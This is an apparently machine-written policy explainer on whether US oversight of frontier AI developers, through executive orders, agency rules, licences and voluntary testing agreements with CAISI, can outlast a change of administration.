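# Can a conditional licence for AI oversight outlast a change of administration?

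## What makes government oversight of AI developers last

Government oversight of AI developers consists of the powers public bodies hold over companies building advanced AI models, such as the power to test a model or hold back its release, and those companies' legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident. A legislature can create this oversight by passing a law, and presidents and agencies can create it through instructions, regulations, licences, settlements and plain agreements. The form matters most when power changes hands, because a new government can cancel some of these with a signature, while others take years to undo or need a vote of the legislature. The durability of an arrangement is how hard it is for a later government to end it, make it ineffective or use it for another purpose.

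The United States is the main test case, since the most advanced developers are there and federal oversight of them rests almost entirely on executive action. No federal statute requires a licence for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets developers volunteer certain new models for up to 30 days of government review before releasing them to trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and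 shared the partners' details with the authorities, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

No licensing law backed the government's request to OpenAI. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". That request came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from Commerce, so companies were unsure which agency was in charge. OpenAI complied, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". De Mooy, a governance consultant, sees no legal basis for the reviews that summer, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. An official can apply that kind of pressure very quickly, and a successor can drop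 it just as quickly because there is no law to repeal.

### The political calendar

Control of Congress will pass to the Democrats in January 2027, and Trump will leave office in January 2029. The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026 and will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump keeps the veto until he leaves. He told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" and then "at some point" would probably make deals (NPR, 2026, *Democrats win full control of Congress*).

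A federal statute on frontier AI before 2029 probably needs Trump's signature, because the Democrats don't have enough votes to override a veto on their own. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so they would need about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate. Even ending debate on most Senate bills takes 60 votes, four more than they have. Some Republicans favour new rules, but in early December lawmakers still had no consensus on the core ideas or on whether a federal law should displace state laws (preemption), as Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), also calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

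The president who takes office in January 2029 might inherit a statute that has barely taken effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act, one of three frontier AI bills that *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares, would take effect eighteen months after enactment. If the bill were signed in July 2027, those provisions would start in the month of the inauguration.

Policy can also change within a single administration. Trump came to office promising to keep government out of the industry's way, but within eighteen months his officials were intervening with individual companies, which Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) calls a "shadow AI policy". According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, he called off a first signing of the June order because he did not want to slow innovation. He then signed one anyway.

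### Six legal forms

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. The Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as the lawyer Jonathan Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency makes under a statute, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments. An interim rule generally takes effect first, and the agency takes comments afterwards. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole in its chip controls, through which Chinese AI developers had been renting computing power on restricted chips in data centres outside China.

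An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It has legal force only if the president draws on a power that the Constitution gives or Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). In April 1992, for instance, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order requiring federal contractors to tell their employees that they were not legally required to join a union.

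A conditional licence is official permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and it holds only while its holder meets stated conditions. It does not require the holder to act. For example, American chipmakers need licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then.

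In September 2026, six firms signed the White House accord on superintelligence with Trump, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to the title and summary of Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The words "aim to" make the review a pledge, and a company cannot be fined for missing the date.

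A consent order also requires a company's agreement, but an agency or court enters it as a binding order, so breaking it carries penalties. In 2012 Facebook accepted a twenty-year consent order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over its privacy promises. The commission later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

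The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and withdraw licences, uses "order" to mean an agency's final decision in any matter other than rulemaking, including a decision on a single licence. An executive order instead comes from the president, and this difference determines who can go to court.

### Authority over developers and duties on developers

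People use "mandate" for two things that behave differently after an election. One is a public body's legal authority over developers. Senator Adam Schiff's pending MONITOR Act would create this kind by requiring developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model. The other is a legal duty that developers themselves carry, such as California's reporting requirement or the annual independent audit that Illinois will require from 2028.

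An official can let an authority lapse by not using it. A president who disliked oversight could end it without changing the statute by telling the licensing office to approve every application. A company's duty to report is harder to end this way, because a company that stops filing breaks the law even if the administration has no interest in the reports. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so under a federal duty of this kind, a company that stopped reporting in 2030 could still be penalized after the next president takes office in January 2033. That risk is a reason to keep complying through a lax administration, although a company might reasonably bet that the following one will be lax too.

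Executive Order 14409 imposes no duty on developers and creates no power to compel them. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service says the order stops short of formal licensing and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

### Five questions to put to each form

The durability of any of these arrangements comes down to five questions:

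1. Who can end it?
2. What procedure must they follow?
3. How long does that take?
4. Who can sue to keep it?
5. What remains afterwards?

Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, had about as little protection from repeal as possible. Any later president could end it alone with a signature. No statute sets general requirements for issuing an executive order, and there is no penalty for skipping the drafting steps that President John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962, as Richards notes. Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Supreme Court has held that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act. Challengers can sue the agencies that carry out an order, but this is little help to someone who wants an order kept.

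Some federal oversight of AI continued after Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, so people who called the rescission a total loss at the time were partly wrong. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute stayed open and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It still tests frontier models. Some of the tasks in Biden's order also reappeared in similar form in Trump's order of June 2026.

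An agency rule is much more likely to last. The National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* defines rulemaking as the process for "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency that wants to remove a rule ordinarily has to go through the same kind of process that produced it.

Safety conditions in a licence are hard to protect from a new administration, because the licensed company has the best access to the courts but the least interest in defending them. The Act's definition of licensing covers revoking, suspending, amending and "conditioning" a licence, and an agency's final decision on any of these is an order that a court may be able to review. A company could therefore go to court if an agency revoked its licence, but it would not complain if the agency deleted conditions it finds a burden. Anyone else who objects must first persuade a federal court that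 the deletion caused them a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a somewhat higher risk of an accident, shared by everybody. Whether a conditional licence can outlast a change of administration depends a good deal on whether its designers find somebody else to defend the conditions.

### Revocation, neglect and redirection

Formal revocation is the easiest failure to see. President Bill Clinton reversed George H. W. Bush's 1992 policy on union notices in February 1993, President George W. Bush reversed it again in February 2001, and President Barack Obama reversed it once more in January 2009 (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). Each reversal came within weeks of an inauguration that changed the party in the White House. An order does have the slight advantage of staying in force until somebody acts. Ed Gillespie, an adviser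 to the younger Bush, said in 2008 of an order on budget earmarks that "future presidents have to repeal or live with" it.

Under neglect, oversight stops even though the rule remains in force, either because officials do not act on breaches or because nobody funds the work. In his first week as president, Obama ordered the closure of the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but it was still open fifteen years later. Congress had blocked the funds for moving detainees, and a president cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The clearinghouse for AI-related security flaws set up by Executive Order 14409 is vulnerable in the same way, because the Treasury, which leads it, did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget.

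Neglect is also hard to prove from outside. Lawmakers have faulted Commerce for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that the department's agents had investigated for suspected chip smuggling, but the department maintains that it followed proper procedure. Neglect of model testing is even harder to prove. The White House finalised its testing framework by early August 2026 but had not released it the following month, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place, as CBS News reported. If a later administration quietly stopped reviewing models, the public might learn of it only if a company chose to mention it. De Mooy argues for published thresholds and fixed timelines on grounds of accountability. They would also help oversight last, because journalists and congressional committees could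 point to a missed deadline.

Redirection is the use of a surviving power for a different purpose. Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive goods and knowledge out of foreign hands, but in June 2026 Commerce used them on Anthropic's models, which took the models away from Americans too. One industry source warned Axios of "downstream consequences" from enforcing technology policy this way. Redirection can make oversight stricter, as it did here, but the same discretion would let an administration punish a company it disliked or spare one it favoured. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, told Gold that the government may properly recall dangerous models, but he called its current approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

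Broad wording makes this problem worse. A president who can use a vaguely worded power for new purposes has little reason to ask Congress to repeal it, so the powers that last longest may be those whose later use was hardest to predict when Congress granted them.

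## Executive orders and agency rules

From January 2024 until January 2025, companies training the largest AI models had to tell the US government what they were building and how it had performed in safety tests. President Biden created that duty with Executive Order 14110, and President Trump ended it with another order. The Commerce Department had drafted an agency rule that would have given the duty a firmer legal basis, but did not finish it before Biden's term ended.

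### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

In section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that somebody could easily modify to be good at them. Helping non-experts make biological weapons is one of the order's examples. Each company had to report:

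- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack;
- who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how securely;
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much power they had.

Nobody knows for certain how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so Biden used computing power as a temporary proxy. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The duty also covered any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

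Biden based all this on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that helps the government secure supplies for national defence. It lets the president collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the military. Commerce explained its reasoning in the Federal Register (2024) when it proposed the reporting rule. It argued that makers of aircraft and security software already use AI, so the armed forces will come to depend on the most capable models. The government therefore needs to know who is building them, whether they are reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them. Commerce relied on the last point to bring tests for biological weapons risk under the Act.

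A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, and that Biden lacked authority for parts of his order. But the act's wording on information is broad, and Commerce already had regulations for surveying industries under it, so a court might well have accepted a survey of AI developers. A permanent system of safety reports was harder to justify. The reporting duty ended before any court ruled on the question.

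On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce met his deadline by sending a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developers. It did not propose a rule for another seven and a half months. Under the proposal, companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and on their plans for the next six months. A company that no longer fell under the rule would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. Commerce also proposed to narrow the test for computing clusters by raising the minimum networking speed from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024).

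The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Commerce then had about a hundred days to answer the comments and publish a final rule, but it didn't finish in time.

### What ended on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which lists it as item (ggg) of 78 actions (Federal Register, 2025). Some accounts confuse this order with Executive Order 14179, which set out Trump's own AI policy on 23 January, the date given in his later order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

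The reporting duty was in effect until that Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. The revocation removed the president's instruction to Commerce. The department kept its legal power, because the Defense Production Act was still law and Commerce held its share of that power through Executive Order 13603, an older order that wasn't on Trump's list. A commerce secretary who wanted the reports could have sent developers a new survey in February 2025, but in practice the reporting depended on the president's instruction.

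The proposed rule had no legal force yet, so Trump had nothing to repeal. He froze unfinished rules across the government on the same day. In its briefing *AI tug-of-war* (2025), the law firm Baker McKenzie expected his officials to scrutinise the reporting rule closely and perhaps block it.

Much of the rest survived. In *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sorted the results of Biden's order into standalone projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations, and expected only the standalone projects to be fairly safe. Agencies had already published those. "The reports have been written", Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, and anybody could still use them. Technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology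 (NIST) also stayed available. It had always been voluntary, so it lost no legal force, and companies were already using it as a benchmark.

The AI Safety Institute and its staff survived for a different reason. Commerce had set up the institute under powers it already had, as ARI pointed out. Many people assumed that Biden's order had created it, since Commerce announced it a day after he signed. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had also asked Congress to give the institute a permanent basis in law. No comparable coalition wanted to keep the reporting duty, which took companies effort and gave them little in return.

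Other parts of Biden's AI policy survived the revocation but were replaced within months. The White House budget office had issued two memoranda on how federal agencies should use and buy AI, and the law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), advised its clients to watch whether they would remain in force. Trump told the budget office on 23 January to revise them, and it replaced both in April. He also initially kept an order on AI data centres that Biden had signed in his last week in office. Trump told reporters that it sounded like something he would like, but in July 2025 he revoked it and issued his own.

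After Biden's order was revoked, Trump's Executive Order 14179 told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Where that would take time, agencies were to give "all available exemptions" in the meantime. Revoking an order alone leaves in place what agencies did under it, but a review clause like this one can reach those actions too.

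### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump's own order on frontier models has a much thinner legal basis. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, relies on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute as the source of his authority. He needed no statute because he wanted only to invite companies to participate, whereas Biden had cited the Defense Production Act in order to compel them.

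Section 3(a) gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not learn the exact threshold. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should apply only to a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", but the order contains no such limit.

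Under section 3(b), developers can voluntarily ask whether a model counts as covered, submit a covered model for the 30-day review, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners' privileged access may last before the public gets the model, if the public ever does. A company that takes part could therefore wait much longer than 30 days to release its model, although many press reports treated the 30 days as a countdown to public release.

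Section 3(c) reassured the industry by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Just Security notes that Trump could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. Section 3(c) therefore did not prevent Commerce from using its export-control powers against Anthropic's newest models ten days after Trump signed the order.

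Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. This wording is standard and also appears in the order that revoked Biden's. A developer therefore could not sue under the order if officials kept a model for 45 days, and a member of the public could not sue under it if the NSA never tested anything. To sue, either would need to rely on another law.

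The main change in drafting was the cut in the review window to 30 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the version Trump had planned to sign on 21 May 2026 allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) also reports the 90-day figure, from an earlier outline. Sacks called the cut to 30 calendar days a "game changer" because companies could fit the review into their other launch preparations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought it a minor win in an order that was otherwise "substantially the same". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an even earlier draft would have made the review compulsory.

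The review period shrank by two-thirds in twelve days, with no public notice, comment period or published explanation. A later president could lengthen it just as easily.

Trump's order is also narrower in subject. It covers only cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's also asked for test results on biological weapons, influence operations and models that might copy themselves. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security.

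### What a successor could do on the first day

A president who takes office in January 2029 could revoke Executive Order 14409 with one line in a longer list of revocations. The effect on companies would be smaller than in 2025 because the order doesn't require anything of developers. They could keep sharing models, and CAISI could keep testing them under its separate agreements with companies. Agencies would lose the assignment and the political backing, so the work would depend on whether officials at the NSA or Commerce still wanted to do it.

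A quieter option is to leave the order in place and ask the NSA to raise the classified threshold until no model qualifies. Few people outside the government would notice, because the White House had not published its testing framework as of 13 October. Conner (2026) asked that day, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers.

A president who wanted stricter oversight would have a harder job on the first day. Deleting section 3(c) would not make the review compulsory, because the order has no statutory power behind it. The quickest route would be to revive Biden's approach under the Defense Production Act, and Commerce's 2024 survey suggests that reports could start arriving within about three months. That would restore a duty to provide information but would not give anyone the power to block a model's release.

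### Why a finished rule is harder to undo

If Commerce had finished its reporting rule, Trump could not have ended it by signing an order. Repealing an ordinary rule takes a new round of notice and comment. The agency must answer the important comments and publish its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the repeal takes effect. Anyone the repeal injures can then ask a court to set it aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Three Supreme Court decisions settle most of what that test requires.

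In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency repealing a rule must give a reasoned explanation and consider the obvious alternatives. In 1977 the Transportation Department had required carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement in 1981, reasoning that carmakers would mostly choose belts that drivers could detach. The Court found the cancellation unlawful because the department had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead. The decision didn't oblige the department to keep the rule, but the department issued a new version in 1984, and Congress required airbags by statute in 1991.

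*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) limits how much an agency must explain when it changes policy. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to punish broadcasters for a single swear word after years of letting such cases pass. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing course, show that the statute allows the new policy, and give good reasons for it, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old one.

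That second condition decided *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Since 2012 the department had protected from deportation some immigrants who had arrived as children, and about 700,000 people had planned their studies, jobs and families around that protection. The Trump administration ended the programme in September 2017. In June 2020 the Court ruled, again by five to four, that the department had failed to weigh that reliance or to consider keeping part of the protection. The justices agreed that the department could end the programme if it did so properly, but it did not manage this before Trump left office in January 2021.

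The programme in *Regents* began with a department memorandum issued without public comment. The duty to give reasons can therefore protect agency policies much less formal than a rule. That duty does not apply to the president's own orders, so an oversight policy that an agency adopts in its own name starts with some protection that an executive order lacks.

This would probably not have saved the reporting rule from a patient and careful administration. A new administration would have had to answer Commerce's published findings about national defence and explain why it wasn't keeping some smaller part of the rule, such as the biological weapons tests, which would have taken perhaps a year. Reliance would have been a weak argument for keeping the rule, since few people make major plans based on a government survey. The developers with the clearest right to sue would mostly have welcomed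 the repeal.

### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can also cancel a recent rule without any of this. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to disapprove it under special procedures, and a disapproved rule has no force, as explained in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The count leaves out long recesses, so the 60 days can take several months. The Senate needs only a simple majority, because opponents cannot filibuster.

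The president still has to sign the resolution, and presidents rarely agree to cancel their own administration's rules, so the act works mainly just after a handover. Rules that reach Congress after a cut-off date near the end of one session get a new review period in the next. In the last three handovers, that date fell between June and August of the election year. Before 2017 Congress had used the act successfully only once, against a rule on workplace injuries, but it cancelled sixteen rules in Trump's first two years.

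Once Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress passes a law allowing it. If Commerce had rushed to finish its reporting rule in December 2024, the Republican Congress of 2025 could have cancelled it by majority vote. A future Democratic president would then have found it harder to bring the duty back than if Commerce had never finished the rule. Anyone writing an AI rule meant to outlast January 2029 should aim to finish it by about the spring of 2028.

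### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce did finish one major AI rule in Biden's last week. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most capable models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes three tiers of countries. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries had caps, and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get none. Developers could not send the weights of models above a computing threshold to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere, only companies based in the allied countries could store those weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. The rule exempted models whose weights were already public.

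The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with some provisions. On 13 May, two days before the main compliance date, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported the rescission as already done. The mistake was easy to make because one version of the press release described the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated".

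The rule was still law. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process of rescinding it, and GAO found no sign that the department had taken any of the necessary steps. Commerce drafted a replacement that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026 (Eastland, 2026, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*). Companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore a rule that was still law, a problem the law firm Pillsbury raised with its clients.

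The confusion also affected older rules that Commerce still meant to enforce. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release, Commerce issued guidance that a licence requirement from November 2023 still covered such sales (Greenberg Traurig, 2026).

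Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release was a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress. GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that it was. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion, but GAO distinguished between setting priorities and suspending a rule for everybody. When the Education Department eased the return of student loan payments for a year, borrowers still owed the money, whereas Commerce's notice suspended the licensing duties themselves. The reasoning is persuasive, but the decision came a year late and changed little, because a resolution against the non-enforcement policy would have needed Trump's signature.

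Commerce formally rescinded the rule in an interim rule on chip controls released on 16 November 2026 (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates it to the 15th). The new rule removed the country tiers and the control on model weights, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), but it also restored some of the old policy. Commerce now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and its threshold for data centres serving Chinese companies is less than half the amount that exporters could ship without a licence as a small order under the old rule.

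The rule lost its practical effect in a day, although the formal repeal took eighteen months. It was weaker than an ordinary rule partly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts this kind of regulation from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual comment period and the ordinary route to court. Commerce could therefore make and drop the rule quickly. Courts are also generally unwilling to review a decision not to enforce, under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The Supreme Court left open an exception for agencies that abandon their legal duties, but a challenger would still have needed the right to sue. The compliance date also mattered, because no company had yet reorganised its business in response to enforcement, and Commerce therefore had very little reliance to take into account.

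### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules did take effect, but successive administrations reversed them anyway. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, without blocking it, slowing it or charging for priority. The Federal Communications Commission can impose it in full only if broadband is a "telecommunications service" under the Communications Act, which makes providers subject to the duties of a common carrier. If broadband is an "information service", the commission has much less power.

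| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| February 2015 | A Democratic majority on the commission classifies broadband as a telecommunications service and adopts net neutrality rules |
| December 2017 | A Republican majority reverses the classification and repeals most of the rules |
| October 2019 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds most of the repeal |
| April 2024 | A Democratic majority restores the 2015 approach |
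| January 2025 | A different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, strikes down the 2024 rules |

The commission split three to two along party lines in all three votes. Procedure delayed each change but did not stop it. The Republican commission proposed its repeal in May 2017, and the repeal took effect in June 2018, almost seventeen months after Trump's inauguration. Biden's commission took more than three years to make its change, largely because the Senate did not confirm a third Democrat until September 2023.

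The commission could repeatedly reverse itself because courts deferred to its reading of the law. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if an earlier commission had read it the other way. The Washington appeals court upheld the Democratic reading in 2016 and the Republican one three years later. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute for itself and held that broadband is an information service, so the commission had no authority for its rules. A later Democratic commission would need a new statute or a different court ruling to restore the rules.

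This helps protect AI rules that a statute clearly supports, because a new administration can no longer undo them just by announcing a different reading. Rules that depend on a generous reading of an old statute are more vulnerable than before, and that would include a reporting system under the Defense Production Act. Commerce's November 2026 rule on chips has a similar weakness. WilmerHale points out that the department had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access to chips, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and the bill never became law.

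## Voluntary testing agreements and company pledges

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test their new models. Less than five months later Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which ended its reporting requirement, but the testing continued. Three more developers joined in May 2026. The agreements appear to have almost no legal force, so their survival is useful evidence of what keeps oversight going after an election.

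### How the testing works

Each company gives the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024). They also research together how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the Americans, Madison Alder reported for FedScoop, a news site on government technology.

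Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals hide what the models could do for somebody who got round them. Companies therefore frequently give testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Evaluators can then measure how much help the model could give with a cyberattack. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. These agencies give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists on AI and national security that Commerce set up in November 2024.

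By 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements. Some covered unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break the total down by company or release date, so outsiders cannot tell how many tests came early enough to affect a launch. Companies still decide whether to launch. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a model.

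The institute had announced testing agreements with only two developers until Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed that May. Biden's reporting duty had applied to every company above the computing threshold, whether or not the company agreed to it.

### What the companies signed

In 2024 NIST called its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are usually statements of intent that neither side can enforce. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that both agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). NIST described the three newer ones only as agreements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the original memoranda "non-legally binding". That is probably right, but a court looks at a document's wording as well as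 its title, and the wording is not public. The length of the agreements, the notice either side must give to leave, and the rules on who keeps the test results are not public either.

An exit clause would matter little in practice, because a company that wanted to leave could stop sending models or send them the day before launch, and CAISI could stop testing them. The public would have no right to sue in either case.

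CAISI has also used a firmer type of contract, called a cooperative research and development agreement. It announced one with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. Congress created these agreements in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with companies. The statute lets the laboratory keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. The agreements commonly let either side leave after giving notice, so they do less to keep a project going than to protect the partners' information.

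The partnership's first product, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry.

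### What changed after the handover

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to look for foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. He made it the industry's main point of contact in government.

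Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, objected to the loss of outside voices, noting in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that the old institute's mission had included working with academics and civil society. But Oduro also traced the narrowing to Biden's time, when a planned working group on society and technology became one on safety and security, so Trump's officials pushed the institute further in a direction it was already taking.

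The institute's consortium of outside organisations went through a similar change. It began in 2024 with about 200 members and grew to about 280. In 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and changed its scope, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members did not have to reapply, but NIST asked them to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The government cannot rewrite a signed agreement alone, which gives the other party a small protection. A member could refuse the amendment but would probably have to leave the consortium.

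CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI action plan. Neither the old nor the new agreements are public, so what the companies gave up or gained is unknown. Testing continued, but it may have changed.

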